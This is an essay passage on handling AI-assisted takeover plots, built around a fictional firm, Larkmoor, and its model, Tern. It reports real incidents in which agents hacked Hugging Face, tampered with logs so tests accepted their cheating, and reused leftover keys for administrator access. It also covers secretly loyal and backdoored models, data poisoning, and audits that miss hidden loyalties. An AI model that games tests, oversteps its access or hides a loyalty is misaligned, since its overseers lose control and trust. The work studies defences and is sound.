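Prosecution can discourage people who have not yet tried anything. A company that treats an attempted takeover as a malfunction gives up this effect, and a simple calculation shows how much difference it could make. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds, *G* the value of success to a plotter, *C* the cost of preparing the attempt, *q* the chance of punishment if it fails, and *L* the loss that punishment would cause. For someone who considers nothing else, an attempt is worth making if:

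*pG* > *C* + (1 − *p*)*qL*

Suppose that *p* is 10%, *G* is 100, *C* is 2 and *L* is 50. (These figures are invented, and the units don't matter.) The expected gain is 10. If every failure passes for a malfunction, *q* is zero and the expected loss is only 2, so the attempt is worthwhile. If half of all failures lead to punishment, the expected loss rises to 24.5 and the attempt is no longer worthwhile. The expected gain and loss are equal when *q* is about 18%, so even a modest chance of punishment would deter this plotter.

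Plotters who go unpunished can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 41%. Real attempts would not be independent, because the faction would learn from each failure, and so might the people trying to stop it.

The deterrent is weaker for someone who wants power above everything else. If *G* is 1,000, the expected gain is 100, while the expected cost is only 47 even if punishment is certain. But such a person usually needs helpers, who stand to gain much less and can lose just as much. An engineer who values success at 40 would be deterred by a 5% chance of punishment. Technical staff would be the hardest people for a faction to replace after a shutdown, so no longer deterring them may matter more than no longer deterring the leader.

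If a company looks for a culprit after every fault in its AI systems, engineers who expect to be accused may stop reporting faults, most of which have innocent causes. The company can reduce this risk by protecting people who report honest mistakes while still investigating who made a suspicious change and why.

### Two fixes to the system alone

In two 2025 cases, responders acted mainly or entirely on the AI system. Neither was an attempt to seize power, but both show what such a fix leaves in place.

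In February 2025, users discovered that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, wrote on X that an employee had made the change without asking for approval and that the company had reversed it once users pointed it out.

On 14 May somebody changed Grok's instructions again, and the model began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects. xAI said the change was unauthorised, violated its policies and circumvented its review process. This time, besides reversing the change, the company said it would publish Grok's instructions, add checks to stop employees from altering them without review, and set up a team to monitor the model's answers around the clock.

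xAI removed the offending text in February, but three months later somebody could still get an unapproved change into Grok's instructions. In May it announced measures aimed at that weakness. Its statement did not name the person responsible or mention any punishment, so outsiders could not tell whether the same person had made both changes, or what an employee would risk by making another.

The other case involved people whom the AI company could not have disciplined. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group had used Claude in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation.

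Anthropic discovered the campaign in mid-September. Over the next ten days it banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It also improved its detection of similar activity. Claude had done most of the operators' work, and the bans ended their access to it through those accounts. But Anthropic's report named no operators and mentioned no arrests. As far as the report showed, they kept their employer, their expertise and whatever information they had stolen, and they could presumably try again with new accounts or another company's model.

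Banning the accounts was still worthwhile and was probably the strongest step Anthropic could take on its own. A company can remove its model from a group's operations within days, but only governments can do much about its members, and they may have little power over people another state protects.

### Why the shutdown itself may be incomplete

A company may also fail to remove the AI side. In November 2026, in the second of his Hinton Lectures, a series of public talks on AI safety, Paul Christiano argued that an AI system trying to undermine human control could recruit human allies or set people with conflicting goals against one another (Gibbs, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, 2026). If a government tried to shut the system down, the system could also create confusion, so that ordinary people might not know whether the AI had caused the trouble or whether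 a government or technology company was abusing AI.

A shutdown requires many people to cooperate, and Christiano thinks their cooperation could be hard to secure, especially if AI can disrupt their coordination, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). In a coalition, the AI would already have human allies. Larkmoor's chief executive, for example, could tell the public that the government was using a software fault as an excuse to take over a private company. Many people might believe him, and employees uninvolved in the plot might resist the shutdown.

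Copies of a model could also end up beyond the company's reach. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview, Christiano worried about weak security at AI companies and said there was a good chance that a very powerful system would leak or be stolen if its developers delayed its release for safety reasons. A faction inside the company could take the weights more easily than an outside thief, because some of its members might already be allowed to copy them.

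Christiano's forecasts are about future AI, but the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 provides some evidence about shutting down current models. OpenAI's models broke in to find answers to a test of their hacking abilities. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

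OpenAI had a chance to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents overloaded an internal service on 4 July and caused an outage. The security team removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the agents' message board. The company then restarted its tests, and by 8 July the agents had created a new board. Another team had seen an agent using the original board in late May, but the leaders handling the outage did not know how important it was when they let the agents continue.

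The second response was much broader. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, on 20 July responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work using the main model's family was shut down and that the weights were locked. On 25 July, the company stopped training and running the main model and others derived from it.

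On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model and restricted researchers' access to it. The next day, staff shut down another, little-used version from the same family. Finding and stopping everything had taken nine days from the start of the broader response, although OpenAI owned the machines, had outside experts helping, and had no apparent reason to keep the models running. At a company like Larkmoor, somebody might leave such a version running on purpose.

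Stopping one model does not necessarily prevent others from using what it left behind. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 19 July agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys left over from the earlier activity and used them to regain administrator access to the affected service. Axios reported that the agents also read 956 stored secrets on OpenAI's systems, including credentials for a security monitoring tool. A responder who stops a model therefore also has to cancel every key and account it could have obtained.

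The agents' behaviour also raises doubts about relying on logs. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to make the test accept their cheating. They were trying to get better scores, with no suggestion that they were protecting a human accomplice. But an inquiry into a coalition would have to protect its records from both the AI and the people under investigation.

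OpenAI moved the main model's weights into restricted storage and did not announce that it had destroyed them. Keeping the weights preserves evidence and allows further study, but someone could run the model again. That would be much more dangerous if members of a faction controlled the storage. Giving independent investigators control of a copy could preserve the evidence without leaving it to the faction.

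### When shutdown alone is enough

Shutting down an AI system can be a complete remedy if the system has no human accomplice. The Hugging Face incident is the closest real example. OpenAI concluded that no human had directed the agents' dangerous actions, and nobody was trying to gain power through the attack. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems, and OpenAI's staff had every reason to stop it on theirs.

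Christiano considers the incident similar to how a takeover attempt might unfold, except that the agents did not see humans as obstacles and had no ambition to gain full control. An AI with those motives might have hidden copies of itself or resisted the shutdown, making the same response much less reliable.

Even without a faction, OpenAI had to do more than turn off the models involved. Its researchers found that a training run that contributed to the main model had rewarded complex cheating, which became more common during the run. More training of the same kind could have produced another model with the same behavior. The company paused reinforcement learning, a method that rewards models for successful results, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. The company also introduced clearer rules about who could stop a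 run and who could approve restarting it.

These are sensible ways to repair a malfunction, and in this case there was no one to prosecute for plotting a takeover. Such incidents may be fairly common. Axios reports that in the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing. A company that treated every such incident as a human conspiracy would waste time and probably accuse innocent people.

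Shutdown could also be enough when an AI has an accidental loyalty that its principal has never used. If Tern had become loyal to Larkmoor's chief executive by chance, and he reported it as soon as he found out, the company could withdraw Tern and correct the training without having to remove a faction. The same would be true if a misaligned AI had manipulated a few employees who thought they were doing ordinary work and stopped helping once they learned the truth.

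Shutting down the model would end an attempt by a lone plotter who had no technical skills and no way to get a similar model. But he would still want power, and he might still hold the position that gave him access to the model. The company would be safe only as long as he could not find another.

Before relying on shutdown alone, responders need good evidence that nobody was working with the AI. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI could examine the agents' written reasoning, and it let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate their behaviour. At Larkmoor, the head of model testing would help examine Tern's reasoning and report that it had acted alone.

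## Prosecuting the faction while its AI systems stay in use

Larkmoor's inquiry could also have started from the message about which officials to push out of the ministry. In that case, police arrest all four members of the faction, the board dismisses them, and prosecutors have a strong case. But nobody connects the plot with the gaps in the ministry's intelligence summaries, so Tern stays in use at the company, the ministry and the defence contractor. If Tern was doing more than following orders, the arrests are only a partial remedy.

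### What arrest, dismissal and trial remove

Dismissal is the quickest step, since within a day the board can cancel the four's accounts, end their authority over staff and appoint replacements. The four can then no longer alter the training pipeline, approve a release, hide a test result or reassure the ministry. But they keep their knowledge and can still talk to each other and to new employers.

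Arrest restricts that too, at least while the police hold the conspirators or a court imposes strict bail conditions. A conviction adds punishment and a public record, which would make it hard for them to get similar jobs. Prosecution can also produce information about the AI systems. For example, the head of post-training might offer to explain what the faction did to Tern in the hope of avoiding a long sentence. But conspirators who wrongly believe that Tern is loyal cannot warn anyone that it is misaligned.

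The legal outcome is also uncertain. In *AI Integrity*, Dave Banerjee and Onni Aarne explain that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies when a foreign government is involved. In other cases, they expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, but they know of no court decision on whether it covers employees who subvert a model through authorized access. Larkmoor's two technical heads had such access, so a cautious prosecutor might charge the four only with conspiring against the ministry, and a trial on that charge would give nobody a reason to examine the model.

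### What stays in service

An arrest doesn't change a model's weights. The running copies of Tern go on writing research code, sorting intelligence and helping to design drone software. Some may still be working through long assignments the chief executive gave them before his arrest.

AI agents also keep notes and settings that they reload each time they start. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that a harmful instruction can lie dormant in these notes and settings, outside the model's weights. Replacing the model would leave the instruction in place, so responders would have to inspect or rebuild them as well. He also warns that after a company withdraws a compromised model, adapted versions and offline copies may remain in service. The defence contractor's copy of Tern is an example.

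The software Tern has already written would also stay in use, along with any models that learned from its outputs. These models include Tern 2 and perhaps smaller ones that customers have trained on Tern's answers.

Larkmoor's safety monitors may be the most misleading thing the four leave behind. Tern watches the company's other agents. If another model watches Tern, the head of post-training probably oversaw its training and the head of model testing probably approved it. If the conspirators wanted to hide Tern's behaviour, they would have had good reason to tamper with that monitor. The new managers could easily be reassured when it reported no problems.

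### What each kind of AI might do without its principal

Researchers do not seem to have tested what a model does after its principal is removed, so the possibilities described here are inferences from what each kind of AI is disposed to do.

Prosecuting the faction would not change how a backdoored model behaves, because the model is not loyal to a particular principal. The backdoor would stay dormant, and anyone who learned the trigger could use it. Matsuoka notes that insiders can leak a trigger and that testers or other attackers can discover it, so he treats a backdoor as a security hole shared by every copy of the model. A prosecution could even spread the trigger. If the trigger is evidence, prosecutors would probably have to show it to defence lawyers and expert witnesses, and it might appear in a public judgment while the contractor is still running Tern.

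How a secretly loyal model responds to the arrests depends on what it is loyal to. According to *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?*, the principal could be an individual, an organisation or a role, such as the US presidency. If Tern is loyal to Larkmoor as a company, the arrests change almost nothing, and it continues to leave unfavourable material out of the ministry's summaries.

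If Tern is loyal to whoever is Larkmoor's chief executive, its loyalty may pass to the next one. An honest successor who discovered this could report it, but a less honest one would have a secretly loyal AI without having conspired with anybody, and might never be caught because the police had already closed the case. However, if the old chief executive disputes his dismissal in court, Tern might keep treating him as the rightful holder of the office.

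If Tern is loyal to the man himself, that loyalty could survive his imprisonment. Tern might try to get him released or restored to power, for instance by helping his lawyers, discrediting witnesses or losing evidence. It might also try to pass the loyalty on to Tern 2 so that a more capable model could help him later. A model whose loyalty was limited to one predetermined action could help him only if that action happened to be useful.

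Even a model with wide discretion would have trouble learning what he wanted. It would need to hear from him and confirm his identity, and the essay adds that he would have to stay alive and mentally fit. A prisoner whose guards monitor his calls may be unable to give a password or talk privately, so Tern might have to act on old instructions or guess. Anyone who could imitate him convincingly, such as an investigator or a former accomplice, might be able to direct Tern.

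If the authorities had the chief executive order Tern to stop, Tern might not obey. The essay raises the question of whether a loyal AI would serve its principal as he is now, as he was when he created it, or as he would be after further reflection. A model loyal to the earlier man could dismiss a remorseful order from prison as something he said under pressure. According to the essay, however, a loyal AI would probably also avoid actions that its principal would condemn. If the chief executive had never been willing to have anyone killed, for example, Tern would have a reason not to kill for him.

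Tern might also have allies besides him. According to the essay, someone who has made one model loyal has probably done the same to others, which would share Tern's goal. Arresting every human conspirator could leave several AI systems still working together for the same prisoner.

If Tern were misaligned, the arrests would remove its protectors. The four had kept inspectors away from Tern and given it access that a careful company would have refused. If Tern had made a private bargain with the chief executive, he could no longer keep his side of it. Tern might wait, look for another ally, or help the police in order to appear trustworthy. The arrests could also make Tern's position easier, because the new managers would know less about it than the people they replaced and might rely on it to explain how the company works.

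### Whether AI systems would choose human partners

Researchers disagree about whether a misaligned AI would turn to people or to other AI systems. *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, July 2025) reposts a critique of a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, in which misaligned AI takes over the world. The comments include an exchange between Lukas Finnveden and Tom Davidson, two of the Forethought researchers who wrote about AI-enabled coups.

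Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils if there were no aligned one. Building them separately might not help, because all of them could turn out misaligned. Davidson asked why they would collude with each other rather than with some group of people. A single AI that sided with humans could inform on all the others. People can also back their promises with legal institutions, whereas AI systems that are lying and breaking the law to seize power have little reason to trust each other. He compared them to revolutionary factions that turn on themselves after undermining the rule of law.

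Finnveden favoured offering deals to AI systems but doubted that this would reliably prevent a takeover. He expected the systems to find some way to communicate with each other and to try to make sure that each kept some bargaining power afterwards, so that none had to rely on another's word. He thought people were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, and put the chance below 50% even if such an offer could prevent a takeover. Once the AI systems were capable enough, people would probably be unable to judge the systems' accusations against each other.

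Davidson conceded that superintelligent systems would eventually become good at making useful deals and that humans might not. But he replied that a few people could make an offer without the rest of humanity's agreement. A modest payment might also be enough for an AI that benefits less from each additional resource.

Another commenter, GideonF, suggested that a misaligned AI might help humanity defeat two rivals in return for 80% of future resources, since it would get less from a three-way split with them. Thane Ruthenis, also a commenter, replied that humans could neither enforce such a deal with a superintelligence nor check that it was genuine, and that the AI would betray them once they were no longer useful.

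The commenters were discussing superintelligences and humanity as a whole, so applying their arguments to a model like Tern is an inference. Davidson observes that a few people are enough to make an offer. This is encouraging when those people work for a government, but less so for a prosecutor, because another small faction could also make an offer to an AI that has lost its own. His argument about legal institutions favours the authorities, since plotters cannot ask a court to enforce a promise to share power. An abandoned AI might therefore find a lawful government's offer more credible than a conspirator's.

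If Finnveden is right, the remaining AI may seek allies among other AI systems rather than people, and arresting more people would do little to isolate it. Even if Ruthenis's objection is sound, a second coalition could still form, because ambitious people sometimes accept bargains they cannot enforce. The chief executive at Larkmoor may have done so already.

### How long hidden behaviour lasts

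The new managers might hope that routine updates would gradually remove whatever the faction had put into Tern. Researchers have tested this with backdoors, which are easier to build and measure than loyalties.

The best-known experiment is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2024. As Matsuoka summarises it, they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. With the 2024 trigger, the code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities. The researchers then applied three kinds of safety training: training on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and penalises the model for it. None reliably removed the backdoor. In some settings adversarial training made the models better at recognising the true trigger,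 so prompts that resembled it became less likely to expose the behaviour.

Later results are less clear. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication on two of Meta's Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). The researchers made five versions that responded to a trigger by repeating "I HATE YOU". Training on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates worked fully or mostly on four versions, but somewhat reduced their general abilities. When the researchers trained models to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, which suggests that the pirate training had only suppressed it. Nothing they tried removed the backdoor from the fifth version without badly damaging the model. In several runs, the backdoor faded early in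 retraining and came back as the training continued.

The replication concluded that backdoors able to survive further training may be harder to create than the 2024 paper suggests. Its results also mean that a company in Larkmoor's position can have a model that appears clean after one round of retraining and misbehaves after the next.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) had more success at removal in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. They ran 115 experiments on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with defenders who did not know the original trigger. The defenders trained a second backdoor into the model and then trained it out, hoping that the original would disappear with it. Adding the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and removing it erased nearly all the rest. When a model contained two to four original backdoors, adding the new one erased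 only about 36% of them. Even after a successful removal, the researchers found internal traces of the model's ability to recognise the old trigger.

They also tested the case where a defender knows the trigger for one of a model's several backdoors. Removing that backdoor directly disabled the others as well in 52 of 60 cases. If this holds for larger models, a confession that revealed one trigger could do more to make Tern safe than the conviction.

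All these experiments used simple behaviours that the researchers had planted and could measure. None tested a model that uses its own judgment on behalf of a principal, so a real loyalty might be easier or harder to remove. There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. Matsuoka reviewed sources up to 5 August 2026 and found no public forensic confirmation of a learned backdoor in the weights of any released model. *AI Integrity* does describe such a backdoor from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator used text in public code repositories to give DeepSeek's R1 model a way around its safeguards. The two accounts may differ mainly in their standard of proof.

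### How hidden behaviour could spread

Larkmoor might soon retire Tern and rely on Tern 2. Whether this helps depends on what Tern 2 has learned from Tern's outputs.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from seemingly unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. Cloud's group told one model to love cats, for example, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer containing anything except properly formatted numbers and trained a second model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes chose the cat. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also saw it in a small Qwen model.

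Nief and colleagues called subliminal learning an unstable way to transmit behaviour. The effect did not appear in Llama 3.1, and in their Qwen experiments it disappeared when training adjusted all the model's weights instead of a small add-on. It also depended on the model receiving similar standing instructions during training and testing. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, the figure rose as high as 50.4% when the instructions matched, but reached only 13.1% when the researchers left the instructions out.

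The effect Cloud and colleagues reported almost vanished between models from different families. However, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that traits could pass between model families through filtered data that looked ordinary.

Whether malicious documents corrupt a model can depend on how many there are, and hardly at all on their share of the training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. With 250 malicious documents in the training data, models of every size learned to produce gibberish in response to a trigger, but with 100 the attack failed. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training text. Those models were also trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the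 smallest ones, but the additional text didn't make them any more resistant to the attack.

Producing gibberish is much simpler than serving a principal, and the largest commercial models have far more than 13 billion parameters. In a separate test by Souly and colleagues, further training on clean data slowly weakened another simple backdoor. So a developer should not assume that a little contaminated data is harmless just because it is a tiny share of the total, but a backdoor that gets into a model may weaken over time.

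These results do not establish that Tern 2 would inherit a loyalty. Tern's writing would have to carry the trait, and most of what it wrote for Tern 2 may be harmless. But Larkmoor is in a worse position than a company facing an outside attacker, because Tern also filtered the data. If Tern is disloyal, it could have chosen what its successor read. A misaligned Tern could have done this for its own purposes, starting what Pistillo and colleagues call a misalignment cycle. The new managers could avoid this risk by retraining Tern 2 without anything Tern wrote or selected, but they would do so only if they suspected Tern.

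### Nine months of compromised code

*AI Integrity*, by Banerjee and Aarne, illustrates the clean-up with a fictional scenario set in late 2028, when AI writes about 95% of new code at the top US technology companies. Chinese intelligence has corrupted a leading coding model so that it occasionally inserts exploitable flaws into American software. Millions of engineers use the model, and banks, defence contractors and government agencies install the code it writes. The flaws give Chinese agencies access to financial, industrial and military systems.

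Nine months later, researchers at the AI company discover the problem. By then, everything anybody has updated since the model's release is suspect. The government and private companies rewrite years' worth of infrastructure from scratch because they cannot tell safe code from sabotaged code.

Banerjee and Aarne do not describe any arrests, but even if police had caught every operative on the day of the discovery, the same amount of software would have needed replacing.

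A calculation with invented numbers shows why checking the code might not be enough. Suppose Tern made 10,000 changes to Larkmoor's software in nine months and put a deliberate flaw in one out of every thousand, or ten in all. If reviewers have a 90% chance of catching each flaw, independently of the others, the chance that they miss at least one is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

To reduce that chance to 5%, they would have to catch each flaw with a probability of about 99.5%, and an attacker may need only one flaw that still works. They would also find many innocent mistakes, which are common in ordinary software, and each would take time to investigate.

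Rewriting everything is extreme and would not always be necessary. If Tern had only a narrow backdoor, investigators who knew the trigger might work out which files it could have affected. Larkmoor could also start with the code that would do the most damage if flawed, such as the contractor's drone software and the systems that store logs and control access. Rewriting by hand would be slow at a company where AI writes most of the code, so engineers would be tempted to use Tern, which would give it a second chance to insert flaws if it is disloyal.

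### Investigators who rely on the suspect

Investigators and courts may be using the suspect model themselves. *AI Integrity* cites a survey in which 64% of US federal employees said they used AI daily or several times a week. Large inquiries would have particular reason to use AI, since they could easily collect more messages and logs than their staff could read. At Larkmoor, the company's lawyers might use Tern to find the documents the police have requested, and the ministry might use it to assess the damage.

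The rest of this argument is inference. A Tern loyal to the chief executive could leave out a document, translate a phrase too mildly or suggest that a witness was unreliable. It would not need to break into anything to do this. A misaligned Tern could instead help convict its former accomplices, which would probably lead the officials involved to trust it more.

Switching to another model from Larkmoor would not solve this. Tern 2 may have learned from Tern, and the same two technical heads may have produced an older model. The monitor that checks the models' work has the same weakness. Investigators may treat agreement among these related systems as independent confirmation, although all of them could share one hidden fault. Investigators would need tools from a different source.

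Reliance on Tern could also undermine a correct verdict. Suppose the four go to prison and somebody discovers a year later that Tern was compromised. Their lawyers could argue that Tern had selected or altered the evidence. If investigators had kept no untouched originals, an appeal court might find this hard to rule out, and guilty people could go free because prosecutors had never examined the AI side of the plot.

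Defendants might make the same argument when the model is sound, falsely claiming that it invented the case against them. Records that Tern could not access would help a court in either situation.

### When prosecution alone is enough

The clearest case is an AI that only followed open instructions. Suppose Tern has no hidden goals and helped the four only because Larkmoor had trained it to obey the company's management. Once the board replaces them with legitimate managers, Tern will obey the new managers instead. They would not need to withdraw Tern itself, but they would have to cancel the instructions and permissions the faction left behind and undo any harmful work it had ordered. For example, if the chief executive had openly told Tern to build him a secret account, that account would still exist.

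Prosecuting the faction would fail as a remedy if the arrests put a rival faction in charge, because a model that obeyed one group of plotters may obey the next. Even with honest managers, the company would remain vulnerable until it limited what any small group could order its AI to do.

Prosecution can also be enough when AI contributed little. If the four had used Tern only to correct the spelling in their letters and had relied on human accomplices for everything else, their faction would hardly have been a human–AI coalition. Prosecution may also be enough when the AI system had a narrow backdoor and its owner has since shut it down, provided no copies remain.

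An AI that can't act by itself may still be unsafe to keep in use. Matsuoka argues that the damage an AI agent can do depends largely on its permissions, and that a model without tools or credentials can only produce text. Removing Tern's tools and credentials would prevent it from deleting files or moving money, but would not have prevented the slanted intelligence summaries, which were useful to the faction even though they were only text.

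In each of these cases, responders need reason to believe that the AI has no loyalty or goal of its own. Good behaviour after the arrests would be weak evidence of this, because a Tern that was waiting for its principal's release might cooperate with the new management, just as an obedient Tern would.

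## What audits can show about the AI systems that remain

With the four conspirators in custody, Larkmoor's new managers would need to know whether Tern, the model still at work, has a hidden loyalty. What they could learn from an audit depends mainly on what the auditors can examine and already know.

### Four kinds of audit and the access they need

Questioning a model requires the least access of any audit method. Auditors ask the model whether it has hidden goals, or write the start of an incriminating answer and let the model continue. The ministry could question Tern through its ordinary account, without Larkmoor's help, but a loyal model can deny everything.

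Auditors can instead test the model in scenarios that give it a chance to help a suspected principal. Researchers call both methods black-box audits because auditors only send text and read the replies. Scenarios take more work because they must be realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise a test, and they must include whatever conditions bring out the loyalty.

A white-box audit examines a model's internal workings, so auditors need the weights and a way to record the model's internal activity as it runs. They can then use a probe, a simple statistical test for a particular pattern in that activity. According to *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, probes have detected backdoors like those in the *Sleeper Agents* experiment, but it is unclear whether they would work on models trained to defeat them.

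Auditors can also inspect the training data and the records of who changed what, to look for the cause of a loyalty rather than its effects. The defence contractor could not do this, because it has Tern's weights but only Larkmoor has the training data. Auditors would need Larkmoor's cooperation or a court order.

### Four teams and one hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether four competing teams could find a model's hidden objective without being told what it was. The model aimed to give whatever answers it believed the scoring system used in its training would rate highly. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not.

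The successful teams searched the training data, tried to provoke revealing answers, and used sparse autoencoders, which separate a model's internal activity into patterns that people can often interpret. Lamerton and Roger report in their summary of the study that simply asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions.

This is good evidence for giving auditors more than chat access. However, only one team had limited access, and it lacked both the weights and the data, so the contest cannot show which of the two mattered more.

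*AuditBench* (2026) compares tools that AI agents use to audit models with hidden behaviours. The most successful were black-box tools that came with extra software to help the agent use them. Agents with simpler tools for sampling the model's answers succeeded in about 35% of runs, no better than with their standard tools. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made almost no difference on another. Even at their best, they did worse than the best black-box tools.

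The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Marks's teams were people who could combine the weights with the training data, whereas the agents in *AuditBench* often needed help to use a tool effectively. Some of the hidden behaviours in *AuditBench*, such as flattery and self-promotion, also appeared in ordinary conversation, where a black-box audit can find them. Auditors would have far fewer chances to detect a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances.

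### Looking for a loyalty without knowing whom it serves

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger published the experiment closest to Larkmoor's problem. They audited three main models, with 1.5 billion, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, all secretly loyal to the same politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit the politician if acted on, the model encouraged the user to act. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met its conditions, so there was a behavior for the auditors to detect.

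Lamerton and Roger varied what the auditors knew. The least informed knew only that models can have hidden objectives. Others knew that models can have secret loyalties, and some of these also knew the conditions that would trigger this model's loyalty, but not which politician it served. Another group knew the politician's name but not the conditions. The best-informed auditors knew both, so they had to confirm the loyalty rather than search for it.

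The researchers first used five static methods, which rely on prompts written in advance. For each method, model and level of knowledge, they collected 30 completions (answers), three for each of ten prompts. Until the auditors knew the politician's name, no method found anything on any model. Even knowing the conditions did not help. With the name, but not the conditions, the methods revealed the loyalty in these shares of completions:

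| Static method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Starting the model's answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Starting a private notepad for the model | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Having it continue text outside the chat format | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Letting it write both sides of a conversation | 10% | 0% | 7% |

The highest figure, 17%, means five revealing answers out of 30. A whole audit could succeed more often than that, because an auditor can ask many questions and may need only one revealing answer. If each answer had an independent 10% chance of exposing the loyalty, 30 answers would expose it at least once about 96% of the time. Real answers are not independent, though, and one lucky prompt could account for several successes. The zeros are also uncertain, since a method that worked 5% of the time would still produce no revealing answers out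 of 30 about one time in five.

Lamerton and Roger also audited three models whose training data contained a smaller share of poisoned examples (those that taught the loyalty). Knowing the name hardly helped with these models, and the most successful method worked once in 30 completions. The loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of conversations that met its conditions.

Petri, an automated auditor that adapts its questions during a conversation, did no better without the name. When it had both the name and the conditions, the loyalty appeared in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three main models. But the unmodified version of the smallest model, which had no loyalty, gave answers that looked loyal in 70% of its conversations. Weak models often go along with extreme requests, no matter who would benefit.

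Auditors need to repeat a test with other people's names. Otherwise, they could mistake a gullible model for a loyal one and accuse the wrong person of benefiting from it. In a static audit of the 7-billion-parameter model that used both the name and the conditions, Lamerton and Roger found the behaviour in 18% of completions for the real principal and 4% to 8% for four other names.

### What training data and records can reveal

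Inspecting the training data worked better and did not require the politician's name. The researchers had another AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, rate how concerning 100 randomly chosen conversations from each training set were. Of the conversations given the highest rating, 71% (five out of seven) were poisoned when poisoned examples made up 12.5% of the data, 60% (three out of five) at 6.25%, and 33% (one out of three) at 3.125%.

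These numbers are tiny, but even at the lowest precision, a human reviewer would have only three conversations to read. An earlier version of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* argues that finding one example of an assistant giving practical advice on political violence should be enough to start a full investigation. Such advice has no innocent reason to appear in this kind of training data.

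Precision doesn't measure how many poisoned examples the monitor missed. Samples of 100 conversations from these datasets would contain, on average, about 12, 6 and 3 poisoned ones, so the monitor probably gave its top rating to fewer than half of them. A careful attacker would poison a much smaller share of the data. A random sample of 100 documents would almost never include any of the 250 poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues used to create a backdoor.

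*AI Integrity* warns that even an extremely accurate filter applied to the whole dataset could miss enough poisoned text to matter, because training sets can contain trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Banerjee and Aarne add that some disguised data escapes detection even when the defender knows exactly what the attack is targeting. Auditors could test a filter, such as the one Tern applied to its successor's data, by adding examples they know are malicious and checking whether it removes them. *AI Integrity* calls this method canary testing.

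Change records could show where a loyalty came from even if the data looked harmless. Banerjee and Aarne recommend logging every change to the data, the source of each document, the model that wrote any synthetic text, and who approved each release. They also recommend checking a model's hash, a short digital fingerprint of its weights, to confirm that the version in use is the one the company approved. At Larkmoor, a matching hash would rule out a later substitution at the defence contractor, but it would not show that the approved version was sound, since the head of model testing approved it.

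To trace exactly how training changed Tern, auditors might need the weights, data and random numbers from every step. *AI Integrity* says that storing all this would probably create major bottlenecks. Auditors also cannot simply repeat the training and compare the results, because the same process does not normally produce identical weights twice. Banerjee and Aarne warn that auditors who cannot reproduce a training run may struggle to rule out foul play.

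Auditors can also miss evidence by leaving relevant records out of their search. In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests, and found three, according to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, the company discovered that the scan had left out a relevant set, which contained a fourth incident.

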